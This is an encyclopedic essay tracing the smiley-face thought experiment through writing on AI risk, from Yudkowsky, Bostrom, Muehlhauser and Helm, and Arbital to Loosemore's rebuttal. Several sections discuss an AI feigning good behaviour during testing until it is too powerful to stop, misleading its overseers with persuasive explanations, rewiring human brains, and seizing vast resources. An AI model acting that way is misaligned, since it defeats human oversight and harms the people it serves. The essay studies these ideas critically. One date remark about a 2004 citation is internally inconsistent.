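Yudkowsky did not think this made safe AI impossible. He wrote that the difference between training and use was "not an unsolvable problem" but one that nobody could patch. Statistical guarantees about a learner's future performance assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Without that assumption the guarantees no longer hold, but the learner may still do well.

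Yudkowsky presented the same view to AI researchers at a conference on artificial general intelligence. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he argued that the problem of Friendly AI has a solution, but not a simple one, and that people who have just heard of the problem tend to propose a simple design that they think will be enough. He recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a starting point for further refinement and reflection. The paper cites Hibbard's 2001 column and his complaint about the smiley faces, but its reference list dates the complaint to 2004, two years too early. A longer version of the paper repeats the smiley-face example.

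Yudkowsky told the story again in an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). This time he explained the result with Hume's Law, the principle that facts about how things are do not by themselves imply how they ought to be. Even if an AI knew every fact about smileys and people, that knowledge alone would not give it a reason to prefer the people.

### A perfect concept of a smile

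Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes instead that the AI's concept covers exactly the human facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. The AI still behaves well while it is weak, but as a superintelligence it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing."

Here the AI has correctly learned what a smile is, but smiles are the wrong goal. People care about smiles largely because they are a sign of happiness. An AI that values smiles for their own sake can produce them without making anyone happy. More labelled examples might help an AI that has learned the wrong boundary around "smile", but they cannot fix this design, because its boundary is already correct.

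Hibbard's contradiction argument does not apply to this case. The AI with the perfect concept makes every distinction that Hibbard would make, so its behaviour is consistent with any level of intelligence. Hibbard's forecast that machines will surpass people at reading faces does not answer Yudkowsky either, since Yudkowsky already assumes perfect recognition.

Yudkowsky's example of a severed face with wires in it has a flaw. Hibbard would probably not call that a smile, and a perfect concept of a smile would then exclude it. But the AI could drug living people or alter their brains so that they smiled all day. Hibbard's later rule about averaging people's happiness would remove the reward for making extra people, but the AI would still have a reason to alter the existing ones.

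A better defence of Hibbard is that he wanted machines to recognise happiness, using faces, voices and body language as evidence, and never proposed smiles as the goal. If the machines learned to detect happiness itself, an AI whose goal was to maximise the happiness they detected would gain nothing from forcing people to smile. But the 2001 column describes learning from outward expressions, and a powerful enough AI could fake voices and gestures as well as faces. The column does not explain how the machines would learn to detect the feeling behind these expressions.

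### The objection to the 2004 design

In Hibbard's 2004 design, human agreement trains the AI to recognise happiness, and happiness then reinforces its behaviour. Yudkowsky thought this moved the problem from smiles to agreement. In 2006 he imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" If the AI classified these sounds as human agreement, it could mass-produce the speakers, just as the AI in the smiley-face example mass-produced smileys.

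*Magical Categories* contains a stranger version. The AI makes many things that it classifies as programmers, and these things say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. The part of the AI that recognises happiness learns from these answers to classify hydrogen atoms as happy. The part that controls behaviour can then easily earn its reward by making hydrogen atoms.

An AI would have a reason to do this only if it rated outcomes by how happiness would be judged after the horde had done its work. If it instead used its present idea of happiness, it would rate a universe of hydrogen as worthless and have a reason to stop the horde from changing that idea. But in Hibbard's design the part that recognises happiness keeps learning, so Yudkowsky's objection could still apply. In 2012 Hibbard fixed a similar problem by having the AI rate the future as its models of present-day people would.

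### The comments of 2008

Shane Legg, one of the post's first readers, agreed with Yudkowsky that building an AI to maximise happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal was too shallow to reflect what its makers intended. But he thought Hibbard was right about something more basic, because the key to intelligence might be the ability to form deep abstractions, general ideas that capture what many things have in common.

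Legg cited the layered structure of the human neocortex and AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which gives more weight to hypotheses that compress its observations into short programs. He also argued that any machine that scored highly on his own formal measure of intelligence must have this ability. He therefore denied that a superintelligence would mistake happy faces for happy people.

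Yudkowsky answered that Legg was still talking about telling things apart. A superintelligence would know that a smile on a half-burned face was unusual, but it would not know from this whether to count the smile. He added that one object falls under many deep abstractions. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and an AI that understood all three would still need something to determine which mattered. He also used Legg's point against Hibbard's plan. If engineers reward an AI with smiling faces and it never confuses them with happiness, it will keep pursuing the faces.

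Legg's argument makes the smiley-face example hard to believe if the AI has only a crude idea of a smile. It doesn't rule out an AI that understands happy people very well but has a crude idea of a smile as its goal. Legg allowed that an AI could have happy faces as its goal, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their exchange suggests.

A commenter called Anon17 accepted Yudkowsky's general point but called the example one of the stupidest he could have chosen, and much less plausible than the tank story. Anon17 proposed an AI that puts a drug in the water supply, like the soma in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, and makes everybody profoundly content in a way that people today would find highly undesirable. This example would have been more persuasive against Hibbard, who later admitted that an AI built to his plan might alter people to make them easier to satisfy. But it could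 not fully replace the smileys as an example of a badly drawn category, because the drugged people really are content and the fault lies in the choice of goal.

Another reader questioned Yudkowsky's claim that the AI, while weak, would please its programmers for the sake of their smiles. The reader pointed out that if the AI values every smile equally, the few it can get from its programmers are trivial compared with the number it could make in even a short time with the power to copy faces. Once the AI understood this, its main reason for behaving well would be to trick the programmers into letting it gain that power. It might avoid producing smiles in visibly disturbing ways and tell the programmers that it had grasped the morality behind its training.

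If the commenter is right, the makers are in a worse position than Yudkowsky had described. In his version, the AI passes without deceit because the tests don't include the cases where it would go wrong. An AI that behaves well in order to gain power later might also pass tests that did include them, by giving the answers its makers wanted. To do this, it would have to foresee its own future abilities and understand what its makers are looking for while they can still switch it off. A very weak AI could do neither, so its makers might still be able to catch the error by testing for it early on.

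## Reuse in arguments about perversely fulfilled goals

Anon17, the commenter who called the smileys a stupid example, had suggested an AI that drugs everybody into contentment. Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Singularity Institute soon began using similar examples. Their versions leave out the pictures of faces, and the machine usually alters human brains.

### The Golem Genie and the people in jars

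Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that promises to return in fifty years. By then people must give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If they have none ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory anyone tells it. The chapter appeared in the same Springer collection as Yudkowsky's reprinted passage on the smileys.

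They call this creature a Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly as it is told. A golem told to polish a dish might polish it until it is as thin as paper. The genie has two dangerous properties, superpower and literalness. Superpower means that it can reshape reality by efficient methods nobody expects. Literalness means that it follows a goal exactly as specified, rather than as intended.

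Muehlhauser and Helm use the genie to test moral theories. A genie that aims only to maximise pleasure fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. One that aims only to minimise suffering painlessly kills everyone. The exact definition of pleasure also changes the result. If the programmers define pleasure by certain activity in human brains, the machine could restructure people so that they felt wonderful while lying immobile on the ground. If any reward signal counts, including one in a computer, it could make trillions of tiny minds and set each one's signal to the highest possible number. This last case is the closest to the smiley-face example, because a broad definition includes something tiny that a powerful machine can mass-produce.

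They also consider a machine that tries to satisfy as many human desires as possible. It might do better by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia for them. No utopia could satisfy every desire, because each person's preferences are partly inconsistent and different people's desires conflict. If everyone wanted only to lie on the ground, neither problem would arise.

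The institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction for general readers by Luke Muehlhauser, describes a similar scenario. A superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness might find it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to maintain a utopia for people as they are now.

Hibbard's contradiction argument does not apply to these machines, because none of them has to mistake a picture for a person. Their actions require an excellent understanding of the brain. The scenarios also work however the machine acquired its goal, whereas the 2008 example depends on a classifier.

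However, Muehlhauser and Helm simply assume their genie is literal-minded, while Yudkowsky had tried to explain how a machine might come to have the wrong goal. They connect the genie with real machines by arguing that common sense is a set of human psychological adaptations that an artificial mind might lack. This makes a literal-minded superintelligence conceivable but does little to establish how likely engineers are to build one. They also leave unclear whether the genie fails to understand what people mean or understands and ignores it. Richard Loosemore later attacked both the genie and the FAQ as incoherent.

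The gap matters less for their main conclusion, that human values are complex and hard to specify. They call their cases "intuition pumps", thought experiments designed to draw out a judgement, and admit that they cannot predict exactly what such a machine would do. If a reader recoils from a universe of tiny blissful minds, that is some evidence that the reader values more than pleasure, even if nobody could build the machine.

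### Bostrom's "make us smile"

Smiles appeared again in *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had co-edited the 2008 collection. Part of chapter 8 is about what he calls malignant failures. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, noted in *Superintelligence 12* that these failures leave no chance of a second try, and that they presuppose a great deal of success because only a very competent AI could cause one.

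Perverse instantiation is a kind of malignant failure in which a superintelligence achieves its goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". Bostrom's first example is an AI with the goal "make us smile", which paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. It does this instead of telling jokes because paralysis achieves the goal more completely.

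The programmers might then forbid the AI to interfere directly with facial muscles. Bostrom replies that the AI, still pursuing the same goal, could produce the same smiles by stimulating the part of the brain that controls those muscles. In a commentary on the chapter for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the philosopher John Danaher explained why programmers might not foresee this. People who hear "make us smile" think of jokes because their natural biases filter out the horrible methods, and an AI may not have those filters.

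Bostrom next considers the goal "make us happy". The AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Alternatively, it could copy their minds into computers, give them the digital equivalent of a drug and replay a short recording of the resulting bliss for ever. Unlike the earlier patch, this goal specifies happiness itself rather than an outward sign of it, but it still fails because people want more from life than a pleasant sensation.

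Bostrom anticipates the objection that a superintelligent AI must know its makers did not want this. He grants that "the AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," but answers that its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code. He adds that such an AI might still want to find out what they meant, because this would help it pretend to care until it was too powerful to stop. Writers later disputed whether a machine that understood so much would behave this way.

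### What changed between 2008 and 2014

In 2008 Yudkowsky attributed the failure mainly to a category that the AI had learned from examples. In Bostrom's version the AI applies the category correctly, since a face paralysed in a fixed grin is arguably smiling. The fault is in the goal that the programmers stated, which the AI fulfils literally.

| Source | Goal | How the AI gets it | Outcome | Type of fault |
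|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Human smiles | It learns from labelled examples | Molecular smileys fill the galaxy | The learned category is too broad |
| Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012 | Satisfied desires | Programmers specify a moral theory | People lie quietly on the ground | The theory leaves out things people value |
| The institute's FAQ | Human happiness | Programmers specify it | People sit happily in jars | The goal leaves out things people value |
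| Bostrom, 2014 | "Make us smile" | Programmers write code, which the phrase summarises | People's faces freeze in smiles | The goal is a sign of happiness, not happiness |

Yudkowsky had already used an example very similar to Bostrom's in *Magical Categories*, in which an AI has a perfect concept of a smile. Bostrom's example of paralysed people shows the same fault more clearly, because it doesn't depend on whether a severed face can smile.

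Bostrom states each goal as an English phrase, such as "make us smile", but the phrase stands for finished code, so the AI has no English instruction to misread. In the same book, he describes a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to find a utility function that represents it.

His version therefore gives a much clearer answer to Hibbard, and a reader can follow it without knowing anything about machine learning. But it barely explains how the faulty code got there. A reader may reasonably doubt that anybody would give a superintelligence such a crude goal, or think that a team able to write "smile" in code could write something better. The 2008 version answers these doubts because its engineers never write the goal down and may not know what their machine has learned.

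### Where the rest of the galaxy goes

The people in Bostrom's example are paralysed but still alive, and the example doesn't involve the rest of the galaxy. He discusses that wider danger separately, as infrastructure profusion. EA Forum's *Infrastructure profusion*, an encyclopaedia entry based on his account, defines it as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, at the expense of humanity's long-term potential.

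One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that turns the solar system into computer hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics. A proof would be harmless and exactly what the AI's makers had asked for, but building the hardware causes the damage. In another example, an AI aims to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom counts the unwanted surplus of paperclips as perverse instantiation and the factories that make them as infrastructure profusion.

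The smiley-face example divides the same way. The molecular smileys are a perverse instantiation because they are not the smiles Hibbard wanted and because nobody wanted so many. The nanofactories that build them, and any mines and spacecraft the AI needs, are infrastructure profusion.

Correcting an AI's concepts and limiting its goals solve different problems. An AI with a flawless concept of a happy person might still take the Earth apart for materials to make more happy people. An AI that counted smileys as smiles but had a goal of making only ten would have far less reason to harm anybody. Bostrom warned that even a limited goal might not be safe, because an AI that had made exactly the right number of paperclips could keep using resources to check its count.

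### Edge instantiation

Yudkowsky went back to the molecular smileys on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects that he helped to create. In Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, they illustrate a claim about maximising. For most goals that people might try to write down or teach, Yudkowsky expects the highest-scoring outcome to be a strange extreme. If an AI wants the largest possible number of smiling faces, then

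number of faces = matter available ÷ matter in each face,

so it should make each face as small as its category allows. The argument draws on an observation by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features nobody constrained to extreme values. Here the AI maximises the number of faces and nobody has constrained their size.

The counting argument in *Magical Categories* has a weakness, since it gave no reason to expect a learner's category to include smileys. Edge instantiation does not supply that reason, but it helps because a much smaller error in the category would be enough to cause the failure. A maximiser would search out even one tiny, easily made object that the category wrongly included.

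Yudkowsky argues that an AI may fulfil its goal perversely even if it is not built to maximise. In his example, an AI has to fill a cauldron and scores 1 if it contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so more water earns nothing extra. But if the AI is 99.9 per cent sure of success, it can raise this to 99.99 per cent by making helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, which may flood the building. If its makers forbid it to move more than fifty kilograms, it can make small helpers that make further helpers. Bostrom's patch for facial muscles fails in the same way.

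The cauldron example shows that capping the score is not enough by itself, but not that every AI would pursue the last fraction of a per cent. Yudkowsky presents the general claim as a hypothesis. He names three possible approaches: values that cover everything people care about, an AI that optimises less hard, and an AI that avoids large effects on the world. He thought all three were difficult, and wrote that his institute had not yet found a solution.

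*Missing the weird alternative* uses the smileys to argue that people overlook this possibility because they look for ways of producing smiles that they themselves would like. This restates the 2008 idea of "anthropomorphic optimism".

### Context disaster

Arbital's *Context disaster* explains why good behaviour in testing might not last. It contains a fable in which programmers train an AI to produce smiles. At first the AI can do so only by performing its tasks well. Then it discovers tickling, and the programmers change its goal to rule that out. Later it learns that heroin would make people very "happy" by the AI's definition. It remembers that the programmers changed its goal after the tickling, so it doesn't use heroin and acts as reassuringly as it can. Eventually it turns every galaxy it can reach into molecular computers that run the simplest things it counts as happiness, which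 are too simple to feel anything.

Yudkowsky also states the problem in symbols. Let U be the AI's score for a plan and V the plan's real value to people, with V = 0 if nobody ever runs the AI. The AI always chooses the available plan with the highest U. In simplified form, a context disaster happens when

V(best plan by U among the early options) > 0

V(best plan by U among the later options) < 0.

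Suppose that when a young AI does its tasks well, it produces ten thousand smiles and has a value of +5 to people. Once it can make molecular smileys, it can produce 10^40 smiles with a plan whose value to people is −100. The AI can switch to this plan without any change in its utility function, U.

The heroin episode adds what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well on purpose until nobody can stop it. In the 2008 chapter, the AI passed its tests only because it had no better way to get smiles. A reader of *Magical Categories* had objected that a clever enough AI would be stalling. The fable includes both possibilities.

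If an AI might deceive its testers, the argument is harder to answer but also harder to check. Danaher complained that no amount of empirical evidence could then rule out a future betrayal. Yudkowsky compared this to testing a business partner on Tuesday by asking for five-dollar bills, before a deal on Wednesday in which a con man could steal ten billion dollars. An honest person and a con man would both hand over the bills, so you would learn nothing from the test. He agreed that short-term behaviour could not settle the matter, but thought other evidence might, such as a record of the AI's thoughts that began before it had learned to hide them. Danaher's worry is therefore justified for tests of behaviour alone, and anyone who relies on the treacherous turn needs to say what other evidence would count against it.

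Only one of the two Arbital pages names Hibbard. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky says Hibbard proposed training AIs on pictures of smiling humans to make humans smile. Hibbard had actually wanted machines to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, so this account narrows his plan to fit the example. *Context disaster* leaves the proposal anonymous because its author had "exercised their sovereign right of changing their mind". Hibbard had asked for similar consideration in 2006.

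### Frozen faces and "tiny-molecular-blahs"

Journalists mostly took up Bostrom's version. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), Bostrom explains why an AI might kill people to make paper clips, and the article then gives the examples of the paralysed smiles and the electrodes. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* pairs the smile example with Ultron, a film robot that tries to save the world by eradicating humanity. Frozen faces are easier to picture than molecular smileys and require no nanotechnology. But without the training examples and the AI's change of behaviour as it grows more powerful, the story can sound like a warning about careless wording, which a careful programmer could avoid.

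The molecular version became a template among people who write about AI risk. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted how often discussions in Yudkowsky's style end with a universe full of "tiny-molecular-blahs". He compared the AIs in these stories to total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of happiness and could in theory also conclude that the atoms in human bodies have a better use. Muehlhauser and Helm had based their pleasure-maximising genie directly on this kind of utilitarianism.

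A writer using the template can replace the smileys with paperclips without changing the argument. But the template can also make it seem that an AI could only have goals of this kind. Carlsmith pointed out that worries about AI are supposed to cover goals that do not fit the pattern, such as curing cancer or a mix of aims left over from training. An argument that depends on counting tiny objects does not necessarily apply to an AI with such goals.

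He also separated two fears that the template combines. One is that AIs will kill people and take what belongs to them, and the other is that they will fill the future with worthless things. Carlsmith imagined a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their own money on paperclips. Their neighbours might find the hobby pointless but would have no reason to treat them as enemies. The same would be true of people who filled their own garages with molecular smileys. Most of the horror in Yudkowsky's example comes from the AI taking everybody else's matter, which would be just as deadly if the AI were making something beautiful.

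## Loosemore's case that the scenario is incoherent

Richard Loosemore thought a machine with such a goal was incoherent, while Bostrom and the other writers who reused the example treated it as possible. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he argued that the best-known stories of AI disaster all depend on a machine with a contradiction at the centre of its design. He thought a superintelligence would notice the contradiction and repair itself before it harmed anybody.

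Loosemore, who worked at Wells College in New York State, presented the paper at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He gave each story a nickname. The "Gobbling Psychopath" is based on a 2008 prediction by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that goal-driven machines would resist attempts to switch them off and would seize resources, unless their designers took special precautions. The "Maverick Nanny", based on a *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus, makes everybody happy with a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore counted the FAQ's happy people in jars as a version of the same story. He called the AI in the smiley-face example the "Smiley Tiling Berserker".

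Loosemore quoted Hibbard's contradiction argument with approval but made a different one. Hibbard saw a conflict between the AI's power and its inability to recognise a human face, whereas Loosemore saw one between what the AI knows about its own reasoning and how it behaves. Hibbard's argument doesn't apply to Bostrom's AI, which can recognise smiles, but Loosemore's, if correct, rules out that AI too.

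The paper exists in three versions. In the most combative, which IEET published in July 2014, Loosemore wrote that "demolishing these arguments is easy". By May 2015 he had posted another, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, on LessWrong, a discussion site founded by Yudkowsky. There he calls undermining the stories only "relatively straightforward", and the "glaring inconsistency" he had found in the people-in-jars story becomes a "prima facie" one, meaning apparent at first sight. In the symposium paper the AI would modify itself to become safe, while in the LessWrong version it would become "(probably) safer". Loosemore softened his tone more than his claim, since he concludes in all three versions that even the worst-designed machine of this type will never become a Smiley Tiling Berserker.

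### The argument in steps

Loosemore's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. The stories assume a particular type of AI, which he calls a Canonical Logical AI.
2. In the stories, this AI treats its own conclusions as beyond doubt, even when people show it strong evidence that it has gone wrong.
3. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong.
4. The AI therefore knows that it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible, which is a contradiction.
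5. A superintelligence would notice such a contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.
6. The redesigned AI would take people's objections into account, so it would never carry out the disastrous plan.

A Canonical Logical AI stores its knowledge as explicit symbols, each with a clear meaning, and combines them by logical rules into statements about the world. Its goals are statements of the same kind. It breaks each goal into smaller steps and tries to maximise a utility function. These requirements apply only to the core of the machine, so Loosemore allows it to use a neural network for a task such as vision.

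This describes Bostrom's examples fairly well, because his programmers write a goal into code. It fits the smiley-face example less well, because Yudkowsky's AI gets its values from a trained neural network. Loosemore could treat the network as a part attached to a logical core, but then the symbols and logic would contribute little to the disaster. The galaxy fills with smileys because the AI maximises a fixed score, and it could do that however it stored its knowledge. So the stories do assume a maximiser, as in premise 1, but they don't need the rest of the design.

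Loosemore called the behaviour in premise 2 the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An AI that follows the doctrine may attach a probability to each conclusion, but once it has reached one, it cannot consider that its reasoning might have been wrong. He read the "literalness" of Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie as a statement of the doctrine. To show that the doctrine was also at work in the Maverick Nanny story, he imagined the programmers telling the Nanny that her plan was plainly the result of a design error. He argued that the story makes sense only if she replies that she doesn't care.

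Premise 3 is hard to deny, because an AI that knew nothing about the limitations of its own reasoning would hardly be superintelligent. Loosemore lists several that any such AI would know about. Many of its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, new information can overturn what it believes, and its probabilities contain errors. Its designers may revise its reasoning methods, with unexpected effects. It also has to cut long searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped.

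In the version that IEET published, Loosemore adds that if the AI ignores its own fallibility when it plans the dopamine drip, it has probably done so throughout its development. He argues that a machine that kept ignoring evidence of its mistakes would never have learned enough to become superintelligent.

Loosemore denied that his argument attributed human feelings or morals to the AI. He claimed only that the AI was inconsistent by its own standards, whatever it valued.

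### Many weak constraints

Loosemore's alternative is a "swarm relaxation" intelligence. Its basic elements need not stand for anything in particular. Each has weak links to many others, and these links act as soft constraints on which states should go together. The elements keep adjusting until they settle into a state that satisfies as many constraints as possible, a process called "relaxation".

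Reading works a little like this. A smudged letter that could be an A or an H looks like an A between C and T, and like an H between T and E. No single rule determines which letter it is, and the reader can get the word right even if one clue is misleading. Loosemore cited an early computer model of word recognition that relied entirely on such constraints and, he said, worked better than the step-by-step programs before it.

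Loosemore wanted the AI's motives to work in the same way. No single goal statement would control its behaviour, so an error in one statement could not ruin the whole system. Its concept of a happy person would include having a body, a life, friends and opinions about what happens next. A molecular smiley has a curved mouth and almost none of these other features, so it would fit the concept very badly. This is a better reason to expect an AI to reject smileys than Hibbard's appeal to intelligence, because it describes a mechanism that might lead the AI to reject them.

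Loosemore's argument depends on the constraints failing independently. Suppose a thousand constraints each have one chance in ten of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least half are wrong is less than one in 10^200. If a single cause makes them all wrong together, the chance is one in ten. When a commenter on LessWrong suggested that the errors might be correlated, Loosemore answered that the constraints are extremely independent, but he gave no evidence. Constraints that an AI learns from the same examples could easily share a flaw, as both halves of the photographs do in the tank story.

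Loosemore also compared how many examples of each design existed. He counted no logical AIs that worked at anything like a human level, and about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, namely human beings. The lack of logical AIs at that level is a fair reason for caution about calling the behaviour of such machines inevitable. But his comparison is between machines and people, and in the text IEET published, he admits that nobody had built a complete AI on the swarm principle either.

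The existence of seven billion people is also weak evidence that such a machine would be safe. A critic on LessWrong remarked that Loosemore had modelled his safe machine on the most dangerous brain on the planet. People do not tile galaxies with smiley faces, but some have killed millions of others, even without the powers of a superintelligence. Loosemore conceded that nobody could prove mathematically that a swarm system would behave correctly. Outsiders could not check his claims about his design either, because he kept most of it private. He thought the mechanism that made it safe would also make it very powerful.

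### Asking the programmers first

Loosemore and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI could check its plans with its makers. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had complained that people imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the AI's code and kindly reinterprets anything the programmers got wrong. Loosemore replied that no ghost was needed, because programmers could add what he called checking code, which would compare the AI's plans with the programmers' stated intentions.

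Yudkowsky had already called it "an extremely good idea" to write code that makes an AI ask its programmers before it acts, but he repeated his warning that an AI built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains. Loosemore thought this made no sense, because an AI with that code would have to ask the programmers before rewiring their brains.

Loosemore argued that Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that the AI puts efficiency above everything else. In the text that IEET published, Loosemore wrote that a trivial change in the order of the AI's directives would invalidate the whole argument for the Smiley Tiling Berserker.

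The two men were describing different machines:

Yudkowsky's AI chooses the plan that will leave the programmers most satisfied.

Loosemore's AI chooses the best plan among those the programmers have already approved.

Suppose an honest repair of the code would leave the programmers 90 per cent satisfied, and rewiring their brains would leave them 100 per cent satisfied. Yudkowsky's AI rewires them because its checking code is an instruction to maximise satisfaction. It is following that code, not overriding it to save effort, and the word "efficient" does not appear in the passage Loosemore quotes. Loosemore's AI must submit the rewiring plan to the programmers for approval, and they refuse.

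Loosemore has the stronger argument on the question he asked. A rule that requires approval before every action does block the rewiring, and Yudkowsky's example doesn't apply to that kind of rule. But adding such a rule is far from trivial. One commenter pointed out that the AI has to explain its plan in terms people understand, and that if it searches for plans people will approve, it may find misleading explanations, which could win approval without altering anyone's brain.

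Loosemore replied with a fuller procedure, in which the AI would first judge whether a plan forced anything on people. If it did, the AI would consult a sample of them, and at any hint of objection it would ask everyone on Earth. A single objection would stop the plan, and people who could not understand it could refuse it. Another commenter objected that one spiteful person could then block everything, which would be worse than a homeowners' association. Blocking everything is a much milder failure than filling the galaxy with smiley faces, though it would tempt the AI's owners to relax the rule.

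Loosemore answered the objection about misleading explanations by saying that a swarm relaxation AI would connect manipulation with deception and harm, and so would treat it as unfriendly. This may be true, but then the safety comes from the AI's motives rather than from the check. A maximiser with the same checking code would still have a reason to look for a persuasive way to describe a bad plan.

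Loosemore showed that a sensible check could stop the rewiring, but someone still has to design the check correctly. Yudkowsky had also written that programmers can make mistakes in the checking code, and he was right. The code has to identify who counts as a programmer and what counts as approval, and he had already described an AI that accepts the chirping of tiny speakers as human agreement.

### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

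The contradiction Loosemore alleged in premise 4 drew the most damaging reply. A heading in his paper asks whether the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility is taken seriously, and a commenter called Furcas answered, "No, it's not." Furcas agreed with Loosemore that the doctrine was crazy, but denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed in it. In their stories, Furcas said, the AI listens to the protests, believes them and updates its view of what its programmers wanted. It carries on because doing what they wanted was never its goal. Furcas linked to an essay by Rob Bensinger that makes this case at length.

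Evidence can show that a belief is false, but it can't refute a goal, because a goal is neither true nor false. An intelligent AI should be ready to revise beliefs such as "this plan will produce more smileys" and "my makers did not want smileys". It can still pursue the goal "produce as many smileys as possible" while doubting everything it believes.

Suppose the AI is 99 per cent sure that its makers would hate a galaxy of smileys. If its utility function counts smileys, the calculation is

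score of the plan = expected number of smileys.

The 99 per cent does not appear in it, except so far as angry makers might get in the way. Now suppose that engineers have instead built the AI to do what its makers want, and that the plan is worth +100 if they want smileys and −100 if they don't. Then

score of the plan = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98,

and the AI drops the plan. Both machines know equally well that they are fallible. Only the one that treats its makers' wishes as the thing it is trying to discover has any use for their protests.

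Loosemore blurred this difference when he retold the smiley-face example. In his version, the AI begins with the silly belief that "human happiness is seeing lots of smiling faces", which Yudkowsky's AI need not hold.

The same distinction undermines premise 5. If the AI has no contradiction to remove, it lacks that reason to redesign itself. One commenter added that an AI redesigns itself by the standards it already has. It might well adopt swarm relaxation to think more flexibly, and then use that flexibility to make more smileys.

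### What Loosemore answered

Loosemore said that when he talked to Omohundro at the symposium, Omohundro accepted without hesitation that the doctrine was implicit in the type of AI he and the others were discussing. Loosemore is the only source for this conversation. Even if he reported it accurately, Omohundro may have agreed only that such an AI would not revise its goals.

His longer answer to Furcas was a definition in five parts:

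1. The AI decides on a plan, such as the dopamine drip.
2. It knows of massive evidence that the plan conflicts with the goal that was meant to justify it. People scream, beg it to stop and patiently explain what happiness means to them.
3. A conflict on this scale would normally suggest that something in the planning mechanism had failed.
4. The AI knows that its planning mechanism can fail.
5. It goes ahead anyway.

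Loosemore said that any AI that fits this description follows the doctrine by definition. He was only labelling behaviour that Yudkowsky himself had predicted.

The definition makes premise 2 true of the stories, but premise 4 no longer holds. The original doctrine was a belief that the AI held about itself, and it contradicted the AI's knowledge that it was fallible. The redefined doctrine is a pattern of behaviour, which cannot logically contradict a belief. A smoker who knows that cigarettes are harmful, for example, is not reasoning from inconsistent premises. Loosemore tried to restore the contradiction by arguing that the AI holds the belief implicitly, since it acts as though it believes its planning engine is always right. But a machine that maximises smileys would act the same way without any such belief, because by its own measure the planning engine has made no mistake.

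Loosemore illustrated the conflict with a superintelligent gardener whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planning mechanism produces a plan to use a flamethrower. The AI knows that the plan will deliver smears of charcoal to the kitchen, and it can hear the cooks protesting. Loosemore thought it ludicrous to suppose that a superintelligence would go ahead with it.

Using a flamethrower to pick strawberries would be ludicrous, but the gardener has a different fault from the AI in the smiley-face example. If the gardener's goal is to bring edible strawberries to the kitchen, a flamethrower won't achieve it, and an intelligent machine would see that. A commenter observed that the plan makes sense only if the goal is something odd, such as separating strawberries from their plants, and that even then picking them by hand would work just as well. Molecular smileys, however, are an excellent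 way to get a high score from a classifier that accepts them. Loosemore replied that the details of the example did not matter, but they do here, because the smiley-face AI has a bad goal and chooses an effective way to achieve it.

Loosemore's argument about the AI's development is stronger. He argues that a machine that took every instruction with insane literalness would cause trouble from its first day, and its makers would fix it or scrap it. This is a good objection to the Golem Genie as a forecast of what engineers will build. It works less well against the smiley-face example, because Yudkowsky's AI behaves well throughout its development. As one commenter told Loosemore, a wrong final goal, unlike most errors of reasoning, doesn't make the AI worse at achieving its goals.

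During the discussion, Loosemore gave up the strongest form of his claim. He wrote that with certain types of planning mechanism "you absolutely would get the crazy (to us) behaviors" in the stories. This did not worry him, because he thought such mechanisms were too erratic to produce a superintelligence. That is a prediction, like Hibbard's claim about face recognition, and it does not show that the scenario is incoherent.

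### Whether the stories stand for a larger class

Some readers thought Loosemore had taken the stories too literally. One told him they were "merely illustrative", because engineers could block any failure they foresaw but could not foresee all of the possible failures.

Loosemore answered that his argument had never depended on any particular disaster scenario. In every such scenario, he said, the AI failed to use a mass of background knowledge when it judged its plans. He challenged his critics to describe any failure that an AI using that knowledge could miss.

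A commenter suggested four ways an AI governed by many weak constraints might fail. It might do nothing, because no plan satisfied every constraint. It might sterilise everybody to please those who want humanity to die out, or sterilise only people with unwanted genes. Or it might rewrite the minds of ethical minorities to end disagreement. Loosemore replied that weak constraints never all have to be satisfied, which rules out the first failure. The other three, he said, would require thousands of constraints to fail independently at the same moment.

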